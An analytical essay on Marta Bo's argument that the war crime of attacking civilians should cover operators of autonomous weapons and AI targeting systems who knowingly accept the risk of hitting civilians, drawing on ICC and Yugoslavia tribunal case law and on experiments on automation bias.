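# Marta Bo on autonomous weapons, criminal intent and the war crime of attacking civilians

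## The question Bo asked and the law behind it

Marta Bo is an international lawyer who studies criminal responsibility for attacks in which a machine helps to choose the target. In a 2022 blog post, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she gives an example. An army programs a weapon to attack military targets, such as tanks. The weapon attacks a bus full of civilians instead, and the operator fails to suspend the attack. Could a court convict the operator of a war crime?

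Bo assumes that the operator did not intend to hit civilians. She then asks if it matters whether he never noticed the danger to the bus or noticed it and carried on. Most people would say it matters a good deal. It is harder to say whether it matters in the law of war crimes, a question Bo had written an article about the year before.

### The 2021 article

*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* appeared in May 2021 in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, volume 19, issue 2, pages 275–299. Mens rea is the state of mind that a crime requires. A responsibility gap exists when a serious wrong happens through a machine and no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

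Bo wrote the article while working on a research project called LAWS and War Crimes (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law, led the project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva from July 2018 to June 2022, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The project team thought a gap in criminal responsibility was most likely for people who use autonomous weapons or share targeting decisions with a machine. Such people would probably lack criminal intent, and there would probably be no causal link between their conduct and the deaths. Bo had already examined the mental side of this problem in a paper for the 2019 We Robot conference. She asked whether complex and unpredictable weapons leave soldiers unable to assess the risk of using them, and whether soldiers might rely too heavily on what the machine tells them or distrust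 it so much that they ignore something important.

In the 2021 article, Bo argues that courts should read the war crime of attacking civilians to cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing them. This reading would better capture what is wrong with launching an AI-assisted attack that might hit civilians. But she also argues, somewhat in tension with this, that it would help only in specific circumstances. In most human-machine teams, the person involved would not meet even this lower standard, because automation changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge what they are doing.

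The abstract of Bo's 2021 article concerns semi-autonomous weapons and attacks in which AI supports a human choice of target. The Asser Institute (2021), the research institute in The Hague where Bo works, also includes in its summary of the article the "killer robots" of public debate, which find and attack their targets with no human involved. Bo claims that even when a human takes part in the decision, there will often be no culprit, as with a fully autonomous weapon. Human involvement is also the more common arrangement. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites the 2021 article for the point that armed forces have teamed humans with machines for several years, and notes that British defence policy now treats this as the "default approach".

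### From a rule of war to a war crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It does not try states, and it cannot try a weapon because, as Bo explained in an early project post for the Graduate Institute, only individuals can commit war crimes under international criminal law. The court's founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute (the ICC Statute), contains a closed list of war crimes, which includes intentionally directing attacks against civilians.

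That crime is based on the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from military targets and to attack only the military ones. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, gives the main terms. Civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected. In Bo's example, an attacker may lawfully target the tank but not the passengers on the bus, however close the bus is to the tank.

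An attacker can break the rule by aiming at civilians or by launching an indiscriminate attack, which strikes military targets and civilians without distinction, for instance because nobody directed it at a specific military objective. Bo thinks that errors by autonomous weapons will more often fall under the ban on indiscriminate attacks, though she concedes that a mistake in identification is not automatically a violation. This is a difficulty for prosecutors because neither the ICC Statute nor Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of international armed conflicts, contains a separate crime of indiscriminate attack in this sense. Courts have therefore dealt with such attacks under the crime of attacking civilians, which is why the full title of Bo's article refers to attacking civilians and its abstract to indiscriminate attacks.

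Not every breach of the laws of war is a war crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain the difference in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for any breach of the rules that bind it, whether or not anyone was at fault, unless the particular rule requires fault. An individual is criminally liable only for certain serious breaches, and only with the required state of mind. Suppose the operator skipped a check that would have shown him the bus. He may have broken the duty to take precautions in attack, but neither treaty makes that failure a crime in itself. A prosecutor could at most use the skipped check as evidence that he meant to hit civilians.

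Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the rule. Abhimanyu Jain, a member of the Geneva project, argues that an attack on a prohibited target does not violate the rule if it results from an honest and reasonable error. In *Introduction*, which opens the journal issue containing Jain's article, Gaeta and Bo are not fully convinced, because the wording of the ban makes no exception for mistakes. On their reading, the strike on the bus could be unlawful even if the operator sincerely believed he was attacking a tank, though that alone would not make him a criminal.

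### What the operator did and what he had in mind

Criminal lawyers divide a crime into actus reus and mens rea. The actus reus is the conduct and any result or circumstance that the crime requires. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2020) explains both elements in terms of blame, saying that people are responsible for what they intended or foresaw and for what was within their control.

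The two treaties differ on the actus reus, the physical element of the crime. Additional Protocol I requires that the attack cause death or serious injury. Under the ICC Statute, directing an attack against civilians is enough, so the crime could be complete even if everyone on the bus survived. Bo's 2021 article is about the mental element, but autonomous weapons also complicate the actus reus. Gaeta doubts that a strike caused by a system's failure always counts as the user's own act.

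Legal systems rank guilty states of mind from purpose down to carelessness. The names vary, and the continental and English-speaking traditions draw the lines in somewhat different places, but the order is roughly this:

| State of mind | What it means | The operator and the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (direct intent in the first degree) | The person wants the result. | He wants to kill the passengers and sets the weapon to attack the bus. |
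| Virtual certainty (direct intent in the second degree) | The person may not want the result but is virtually certain that it will follow. | He wants to destroy a tank, knows that the weapon will attack the bus as well, and launches it. |
| Dolus eventualis | The person foresees that the result may follow, accepts that possibility and acts anyway. | He knows that the weapon may take the bus for a tank, makes his peace with that, and launches it. |
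| Recklessness | The person consciously takes an unjustified risk. | He knows that the weapon may take the bus for a tank, hopes that it won't, and launches it without a good enough reason to run the risk. |
| Negligence | The person fails to see a risk that a careful person would have seen. | It never occurs to him that the weapon could confuse the two, though a careful operator would have thought of it. |

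Below negligence lies plain accident, where even a careful operator would have foreseen nothing.

The line between dolus eventualis, a concept from continental law, and recklessness, which comes from the common law, has long been disputed. Bo and colleagues report that some scholars distinguish them by the person's attitude to the harm he risks. A reckless person is averse to the harm, while dolus eventualis requires only that he accept it or be indifferent to it. Other writers use "recklessness" for both. The abstract of the 2021 article groups them as "risk-taking mental elements". In the bus example, it would often be hard to prove which attitude the operator had.

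Nobody disputes that purpose and virtual certainty are enough under both treaties. Negligence is not enough under Additional Protocol I, according to the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The dispute is about the mental states in between, especially whether the ICC's requirement of an "intentional" attack includes dolus eventualis. Bo expects a good share of cases to fall in or below this middle ground. She wrote in 2020 that using an autonomous weapon to kill civilians on purpose is plainly a war crime, but that reckless or negligent failures to stop the weapon are more likely.

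A lower standard could be right and still convict few people. Dolus eventualis and recklessness both require that the person saw the risk, since nobody can accept a possibility he has not considered. Suppose that the operator's screen labels the bus as a tank and he believes it. He is then negligent at worst, and a court applying Bo's standard would acquit him, as would a court that required purpose. The reach of her proposal therefore depends on how often operators doubt the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output despite contrary information.

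An operator may know that the system makes mistakes in general and still be sure that it is right about the vehicle in front of him. Whether he counts as aware of a risk to the bus depends on how specific the foresight has to be. A court that accepted very general knowledge would convict many more operators than one that required foresight about the particular strike.

### Approving, vetoing and receiving proposals

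"Human-machine team" covers several arrangements, and the operator's legal position differs between them. Writers on the subject often describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Oimann (2023) uses this classification in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* but notes that others contest it.

In some systems a person must approve each attack. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets by itself, and rank them once selected. In the bus case, the software would detect the vehicle, mark it as a tank and wait for the operator, who would then confirm the target. Confirming is a positive act, so the court would mainly have to decide what he knew or suspected when he did it.

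Other systems attack unless somebody stops them, and the person watching has only a veto. Oimann puts defences against rockets and mortar shells, such as Israel's Iron Dome, in this group. Bo's operator is in much the same position, because she asks about his failure to suspend the attack. A prosecutor would have to show that a person can commit this crime by doing nothing, which is uncertain at the ICC. A veto is also little use in practice if the weapon works faster than the person can check. Under the American definition such a weapon is autonomous, not semi-autonomous, so the example of the bus is at the edge of what the 2021 abstract describes.

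A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets and a person decides, so the attack need not involve an autonomous weapon. The bus would appear on a list as a tank, an officer would approve the entry, and a crew would fire an ordinary missile at it. Humans would perform every step of the attack, which makes the actus reus much easier to establish, but the officer's belief about the target would come from the software. Bo draws on an observation by Anna Turek and Richard Moyes of Article 36 that such software works much like an autonomous weapon until force is used, because both match sensor readings against stored target profiles. She adds that an army could turn some of these systems into autonomous weapons by removing the human step.

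Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. No treaty defines the term "autonomous weapon", and Gaeta and Bo mention a report that found at least twelve definitions in use. They did not require their contributors to use a single definition, because responsibility depends on how autonomy affects the person's role in the attack.

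### The responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap is older than the legal debate about the ICC. Oimann traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who used it for autonomous machines in 2004, and to Robert Sparrow, who applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Those who believe in the gap argue that it would be unfair to blame people for the behaviour of a machine they no longer control. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because it has no consciousness and nobody can meaningfully punish it.

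Deliberate misuse does not create a gap of this kind. If an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator sends it to attack them, the weapon is a tool for an ordinary crime and that person is guilty. Oimann calls these the easy cases. In the hard cases, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. An example would be a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank after competent people have tested it properly and used it with care. Strictly speaking, no war crime has then taken place, even if civilians died, because the definition of the crime includes a state of mind that nobody had.

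The operator who saw that the weapon might hit the bus and went ahead belongs in neither group. He did not set out to kill civilians, but he was hardly blameless, and Bo wants the crime widened to cover him.

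## What the statute and the judgments say about risk-taking

Two provisions of the ICC's Statute mostly determine whether the court could convict an operator who knew that his weapon might mistake the bus for a tank. Neither provision contains the word "risk". Article 8(2)(b)(i) defines the crime of attacking civilians in international wars. Article 30 sets the state of mind required for every crime before the court, unless another provision sets a different one.

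### The wording of the crime

The offence is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and a companion text, the Elements of Crimes, divides it into parts. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, quotes the relevant ones: the perpetrator directed an attack, its object was civilians, and he intended civilians to be its object. The last part requires that the operator meant to target civilians, not merely that he meant to launch the weapon.

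A parallel provision covers civil wars. The ICC (2019) listed its elements in the trial judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander. It included the general test from Article 30, which requires that the accused either meant to cause the consequence or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, as reproduced on Public.Law, requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends his conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists.

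Suppose the operator thinks there is one chance in ten that the vehicle ahead is a bus. If the vehicle's civilian character counts as a circumstance, he would have to be aware that it *is* a bus, and he is aware only that it may be. If hitting civilians counts as a consequence, he would have to be aware that it *will* happen, and he thinks it probably won't. He would not be guilty either way, unless a court reads "will" as "may".

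The opening words of Article 30, "Unless otherwise provided", complicate this. Someone who wants the crime to cover risk-taking can argue that "intentionally" in Article 8 provides otherwise, by having a wider meaning than "intent" in Article 30. But the opening words also allow for a stricter meaning. Article 30 would have required intent anyway, so perhaps the drafters put "intentionally" in Article 8 because they wanted a stricter test. Coco leans towards this reading, and treats the crime as adding an element of will to the general test.

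### Indiscriminate attacks as evidence of intent

Bo traces how indiscriminate attacks have been treated as attacks on civilians through two cases at the Yugoslavia tribunal, Blaškić in 2000 and Galić in 2003. Stanislav Galić was the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. Bo also cites the Ntaganda case at the ICC.

According to a digest of case law by the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges in Galić thought that a court could infer from some apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target, depending on the evidence in each case. In Blaškić, the judges inferred from the choice of weapon that the attackers had wanted to hit civilians. The attackers had fired "baby-bombs", home-made mortars that flew irregularly and were hard to aim, into Stari Vitez, where they killed and injured many Muslim civilians.

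The ICC has reasoned similarly. Coco cites Ntaganda and the 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, for the point that the indiscriminate nature of an attack can help prove intent. But the accused must at least have known that there were civilians in the area.

A judge can infer intent from the use of an indiscriminate weapon, or from shelling that makes no military sense, but this does not lower the standard, because the judge must still conclude that the accused was aiming at civilians. The inference fails if the defence has another believable explanation. Under a risk standard, the prosecutor could accept that the accused was aiming at a tank and would only have to prove that he knew he might hit a bus.

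The inference in Blaškić is weakest against the people Bo is worried about, because the operator of an AI weapon will usually have another explanation. Someone who fires home-made mortars into a town can hardly claim to have been aiming at the barracks, but someone who launches a weapon built to recognise tanks can say that he chose it to avoid hitting anything else, and in most cases this will be true.

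A high enough error rate would change that. If the operator knew that his weapon mistook every second bus for a tank, the weapon would begin to look like a baby-bomb. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that using a weapon that by its nature cannot tell military from civilian objects may amount to a direct attack on civilians. But nobody has settled how high the error rate of an autonomous weapon must be for it to count as one. In 2025 Bo asked whether a rate of 50% or 70% would make such a weapon indiscriminate in itself, and thought the question hard to resolve.

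The law of war and criminal trials also treat doubt differently. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, but in court, as the Ntaganda judges pointed out, the prosecution has to prove the victim's status. The judges made no finding of murder for people who died during the assault on Mongbwalu, including children and the elderly. The fighters on the other side wore no common uniform and included women and children, and there was no specific evidence of how these victims had died. So an operator who is in doubt about the bus must hold his fire, but a court cannot convict him merely because he was in doubt.

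### Two treaties, two standards

Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" where the ICC Statute uses "intentionally". According to the Red Cross commentary, which Coco quotes, acting wilfully includes "recklessness", the attitude of someone who "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The commentators use the common-law word but describe dolus eventualis. The judges in Galić adopted this broader standard at trial and on appeal, and the tribunal's appeal judges did so again in Strugar in 2008. An operator who foresaw that the weapon might attack the bus, and accepted that possibility, would meet the standard.

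The question came up early at the ICC, where a chamber decides before trial whether the evidence is strong enough to confirm the charges. *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar 2009) compares two of these decisions. In January 2007, the chamber in the case against Thomas Lubanga ruled that Article 30 covers dolus eventualis as well as both degrees of direct intent. In September 2008, the same chamber chose not to rely on dolus eventualis in the case against Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui.

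In June 2009 another chamber rejected the Lubanga reading when it confirmed charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia. It held that the accused must be nearly certain that the consequence will occur, which excludes dolus eventualis.

Confirmation decisions only send cases to trial, so none of the three settles the matter. But the Katanga trial judgment of 2014 did not support Bo's position either. In 2022 she cited its reading of "intentionality" as the reason the place of dolus eventualis was in dispute, and she took recklessness to be outside the ICC Statute altogether. By 2025 she wrote that war crimes of this type "require direct intent", citing the 2008 decision. She predicts that the law will move towards standards based on knowledge and risk.

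The ICC considered the crime again in 2025. On 24 July, it delivered its judgment against Yekatom and Ngaïssona, two former leaders of the Anti-Balaka militia in the Central African Republic (Heinze, *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, 2025). Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic* (2025) lists intentionally directing an attack against the civilian population among the charges that led to convictions, and reports sentences of 15 years for Yekatom and 12 for Ngaïssona. The militia had waged a campaign against Muslim civilians, so the case is very different from that of an operator who meant to hit a tank. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

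Some scholars would make the ICC's standard stricter still. Bo treats virtual certainty as sufficient, and most writers agree. So does Héctor Olásolo, who reads Article 30 as covering a person who accepts the forbidden result as a necessary consequence of his main purpose. Kai Ambos, a German scholar of international criminal law, does not. He argues that the attack must aim at harming civilians, so that only purpose will do. (Coco's footnote calls this intent in the second degree, which looks like a slip, because purpose is the first degree.)

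The table gives the likely results for the operator, assuming that the passengers died and that a court would treat the strike as his act.

| The operator's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | ICC Statute, as read in Bemba | ICC Statute, as Bo would read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to hit the bus (purpose) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| He wants to hit a tank and knows that the weapon will attack the bus too (virtual certainty) | Guilty | Guilty, though Ambos would acquit | Guilty |
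| He knows that the weapon may attack the bus and accepts that (dolus eventualis) | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| He knows that it may attack the bus, hopes that it won't, and has no good reason to run the risk (recklessness) | Unclear, because the commentary uses the word but requires acceptance | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| He never thinks of the danger, though he should have (negligence) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

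Bo's reading would change the result at the ICC only in the third and fourth rows.

### Bo's case for including risk

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo argues that a standard covering risk-taking would better capture the wrong. This is an argument about what people deserve blame for, and by itself it carries little weight against a treaty that sets a different standard.

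Her later work suggests a better argument, which starts from the courts' decision to place indiscriminate attacks under the crime of attacking civilians. She points out that a direct attack on civilians reflects an intention to target them, whereas an indiscriminate attack involves a "lack of targeting". The state of mind behind an indiscriminate attack is usually a willingness to take risks, yet judges ask prosecutors to prove an aim that the typical offender does not have. A court therefore has to acquit an attacker who did not care whom he hit, and can convict only one who secretly wanted to kill civilians, in which case the attack was not really indiscriminate. If the crime is to cover indiscriminate attacks, it makes sense for its mental element to fit them.

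The mismatch between the treaties is another reason to include risk-taking. A state that applies Additional Protocol I as the Red Cross commentators and the Yugoslavia tribunal read it could convict the operator who accepted the risk to the bus, while the ICC would acquit him on the same facts. The Asser Institute gives a more practical reason in its summary of the 2021 article: including some forms of risk-taking would make it possible to prosecute more war crimes committed with military AI. That is a stronger reason for states to amend the Statute than for judges to reinterpret it.

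A court could reach Bo's result by reviving the Lubanga reading of Article 30, but this would lower the standard for every crime that depends on that article. It could instead rely on "unless otherwise provided" and give "intentionally" in Article 8 its own broad meaning, which would confine the change to crimes defined with that word.

Tim McFarland, whose book on autonomous weapons Coco discusses, makes the narrower proposal that "knowledge" should include wilful blindness. A person is wilfully blind when he realises that something is very probably true and avoids checking so that he can deny having known. One example would be an operator who switches off the video feed because he suspects it will show a bus. Coco objects that no ICC judgment has endorsed this reading. Even if one did, the operator might know, in this extended sense, that the bus was civilian and still not intend civilians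 to be the object of the attack.

### Objections from the text

The most obvious objection to Bo's argument rests on the word "intentionally". In ordinary English, a man who fires at a tank while worrying about a nearby bus has not intentionally attacked the bus. Bo's defenders can fairly reply that continental lawyers treat dolus eventualis as a form of intent, as its name suggests, and that the Lubanga judges did the same. The words "directing attacks against" are harder to reconcile with Bo's argument. An attacker directs an attack against what he is trying to hit, and the man was trying to hit the tank, however loosely a court reads "intentionally".

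Article 22 begins with the rule, which Lind quotes in an online commentary on the Statute, that a person is not criminally responsible unless the conduct was a crime within the court's jurisdiction at the time. Its second paragraph requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly, not to extend it by analogy, and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. This is awkward for Bo, because the best evidence that the text leaves room for dolus eventualis is that ICC judges have disagreed about it. If they disagreed because the text is ambiguous, Article 22 requires the court to choose the reading that helps the operator.

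The rule on proportionality gives some support to Ambos's view, although the view may seem too strict because it would acquit an operator who was certain that his weapon would attack the bus. The law of war allows an attack on a tank even when the attacker expects civilians nearby to die, provided that their deaths would not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A separate crime, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), covers attacks that the perpetrator knows will cause clearly excessive harm. If accepting a risk of civilian deaths were enough for the crime of attacking civilians, a commander could comply with the rule on proportionality and still be guilty of a war crime.

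The risk in Bo's standard therefore has to be the risk that the weapon will select civilians as its target, or strike without distinguishing them from soldiers, and not simply the risk that civilians will die. Her abstract suggests this reading, because it refers to attacks in which hitting "the civilian target" is one of the possible outcomes. This limit makes her proposal compatible with the rule on proportionality and keeps it from criminalizing a good deal of lawful warfare.

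Her reading would also make the ICC's crime broader than the one in Additional Protocol I, which requires death or serious injury. The Yugoslavia tribunal also required a serious result. If the ICC lowered the mental element and kept the other elements unchanged, it could convict an operator who had accepted a risk to the bus even if the missile missed and nobody was hurt. He may deserve conviction, but neither treaty seems meant to combine a lower mental element with no requirement of harm.

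Under the Rome Statute's current text, the ICC would probably acquit an operator who merely accepted the risk of hitting civilians. Bo has a good case that the crime should cover such an operator, but it is much harder to show that it already does.

### A hundred strikes

The Bemba standard looks different if one considers many strikes together. Suppose, for illustration, that an army plans 100 strikes with an AI targeting system, that each has a 10% chance of hitting a civilian target, and that the errors are independent. The chance that no strike hits a civilian target is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003%, and on average ten strikes will hit one. An officer who knows these figures and orders the campaign is almost certain that it will hit civilians. It is then an open question whether he has met the test in Article 30.

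A prosecutor could argue that he has, because the officer is aware that some strikes will hit civilian targets in the ordinary course of events, and he gave one order for the whole campaign. It should not matter that he cannot say which strikes those will be. Coco notes that an attacker who hits one civilian while believing that the machine is targeting another still has the required intent, so he need not know who his victim will be.

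But the argument would also apply to far better weapons. If a weapon with an error rate of 1% is used 1,000 times, the chance of no error is about 0.004%, almost the same as before. Any army that fights for long enough with an imperfect weapon can be virtually certain of hitting civilians by mistake at some point. If that certainty amounted to intent, whether the army had committed the crime would depend on how long the war lasted.

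For any single strike, the chance of hitting a civilian target is still 10%, and awareness of a 10% chance is not awareness that something will happen. A crew member who approves only the forty-third strike therefore lacks the near-certainty of the officer who ordered all 100, even if both have read the same test report. The officer's near-certainty also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If they all came from a single flaw that was either present throughout or absent throughout, there would be a 90% chance that no strike hit civilians.

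The figures are more useful as evidence of what the officer thought as the campaign went on. Suppose the weapon hits three buses in its first 30 strikes, he reads the reports, and he orders the remaining 70 without changing anything. He can no longer say he trusted the system to tell a bus from a tank. His decision to continue is strong evidence that he accepted the risk, and on Bo's reading a court could convict him on it. Under Bemba, the prosecutor would still have to prove that he wanted civilians to be the target of a later strike, or knew that they would be.

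## What experiments, incidents and wartime reports show about operators

Bo also claims that even dolus eventualis would usually be too high a standard to convict anyone, because autonomy changes what the abstract of *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* calls the "cognitive environment" of the people involved. In its summary, the Asser Institute writes only that the standard could fall short. Bo's claim is largely about psychology, so it depends on how people behave in front of a screen.

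An operator who simply believes a screen that labels the bus a tank sees no risk, so Bo's standard does not cover him. If he realises the label might be wrong but feels confident that it is right this time, he is aware of the risk, though a court might well find that he never accepted it. A court that applied recklessness could still convict him if the risk was unjustified. Trust in the machine is therefore a better defence against dolus eventualis than against recklessness, although Bo's abstract treats the two together.

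### Why operators stop doubting

Besides automation bias, psychologists describe complacency, in which people watch a machine less closely because they assume it is working. According to the research Coco collects, people trust a machine more when they have little to do themselves, when they are busy with several tasks, and when the machine has worked well for a long time. In an army, rank and the stress of combat may increase this trust.

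More reliable weapons may not solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Armies want systems that seldom fail, but when such a system does fail, its operator is probably less ready to notice than the operator of a less reliable one would be.

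Opaque outputs make the risk harder to see. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, distinguishes predictability (what a system will do) from explainability (why it does it). A system that learns from experience can behave independently of what its designers programmed, and it is harder to predict on a battlefield than on a chessboard. Greipl writes about people who deliberately use such systems to commit crimes, but a well-meaning operator faces the same difficulty. If he sees only the word "tank", he cannot tell that the software relied on the vehicle's length and heat, which a bus might share.

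Yet an operator who knows that he cannot predict or understand his weapon knows something about the risk. Bo wrote in 2022 that opacity and speed may make operators "more prone to risk-taking behaviour". If she meant that they would take risks knowingly, her wider standard would cover more operators than the 2021 abstract suggests, though not those who never notice how little they understand.

Operators also have less time. The US military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using it needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had over two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. A smaller staff means that far fewer people are there to question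 a target, although these figures do not prove that anyone skipped a check.

### Experiments with bad advice

The classic experiments come from aviation. As Coco reports, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 1999 that people with an automated aid did better than people without one when the aid worked, but worse when it made a mistake, even though they were free to ignore it. A year earlier, Mosier and colleagues had found that pilots relied too heavily on systems such as engine-fire detectors, even after learning that the systems could fail.

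Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had ten or seven seconds per aircraft. They gave an answer and, in most rounds, then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

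People who know a little about AI seem to trust it more than those who know the least. Participants with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, but these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, according to the researchers' statistical model.

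Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but concede they cannot prove it. The difference remains when the model controls for scores in the practice rounds, where the cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Those scores might otherwise have explained it, because someone who is nearly guessing has a decent reason to defer to a machine.

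Future officers resisted wrong advice more than nine times out of ten, but this weakens Bo's argument less than it first appears to, because a court would see only the strikes that operators let through. Those operators are the most likely to have believed the machine. Better training could therefore save many civilians and still leave a court with the same difficulty in each remaining case.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also have helped the cadets. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that performance in face-matching experiments dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves first. When a decision-support system nominates targets, however, the operator starts with the machine's answer.

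Results from medicine suggest how much this could matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced.

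Warning people about AI errors made little difference in an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), in which participants sorted images made up of dark and light cells. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants who had been warned misclassified 32% of the images, and those without a warning 35%. People who worked without the AI got only 4% wrong. Likewise, the public in the aircraft experiment switched about as often when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" as when it had been tested extensively, but the cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser.

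The warned participants are the most relevant to criminal law because they knew that the machine could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. A prosecutor could prove that they had received the warning, but it would be much harder to prove that they doubted the particular answer they accepted.

The aircraft experiments recorded what people chose, but not whether they thought the AI might be mistaken. A participant who switched to the AI's answer may have been certain, or may have thought the AI only slightly more likely to be right than he was, and so been aware of a large risk of error. Automation bias can therefore produce a wrong decision without removing awareness of that risk, so a high rate of bad decisions is weaker evidence for Bo's claim than it seems.

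*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), a study of undersea threat detection, comes closer to what a court would need to know because it measured confidence. It reports that people relied on automatic cues to a fairly reasonable degree, whether tired or not, but that tired participants were more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator who mistakes a bus for a tank may therefore be more confident than a rested operator who makes the same mistake, and so less aware of the risk.

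In a simulation by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain conditions. They reversed their identifications when an artificial agent disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody reported following the robot blindly. An operator might well refuse to let software decide whether a strike is justified but still accept its identification of a vehicle as a tank.

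It is hard to say in which direction combat would change these results. Volunteers have less reason to be careful than soldiers do, because nobody dies if they mislabel a picture, but soldiers may be exhausted and under fire. The experimental machines also made far more mistakes than an army would presumably tolerate, with about half of the aircraft advice being wrong. Rarer errors would do less harm overall but might be harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. This seriously limits what their results show about an operator with a veto, whose mistake would be of this kind.

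### The Patriot battery and an imagined airliner

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Coco writes that the operators could have overridden the system but trusted it instead, partly because of poor training. Horowitz and Kahn also blame failures in the equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

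The dead were soldiers on the crew's own side, so this was not an attack on civilians. Coco asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian. The crew neither wanted to hit an airliner nor were virtually certain they would, because they thought they were shooting at a missile. Dolus eventualis would apply only if one of them had considered that it might be an airliner and accepted that possibility. This would be hard to prove, because they had a minute to decide and a missile was apparently on its way. Even a crew member who had considered the possibility could argue that the risk was justified, which would also answer a charge of recklessness. Negligence would remain, but the poor training would make even that difficult to attribute to the crew.

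The result could have been different if a second screen had shown the object flying at the height and speed of an airliner, and a crew member had remarked on it before they fired. The prosecutor would then have evidence that someone saw the risk.

In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A crew that did this could not argue in its defense that it had trusted the machine. There may also be better evidence that it knew the target might be civilian than there is for operators who trust a wrong label, though a court would still have to ask whether the crew took in the warning.

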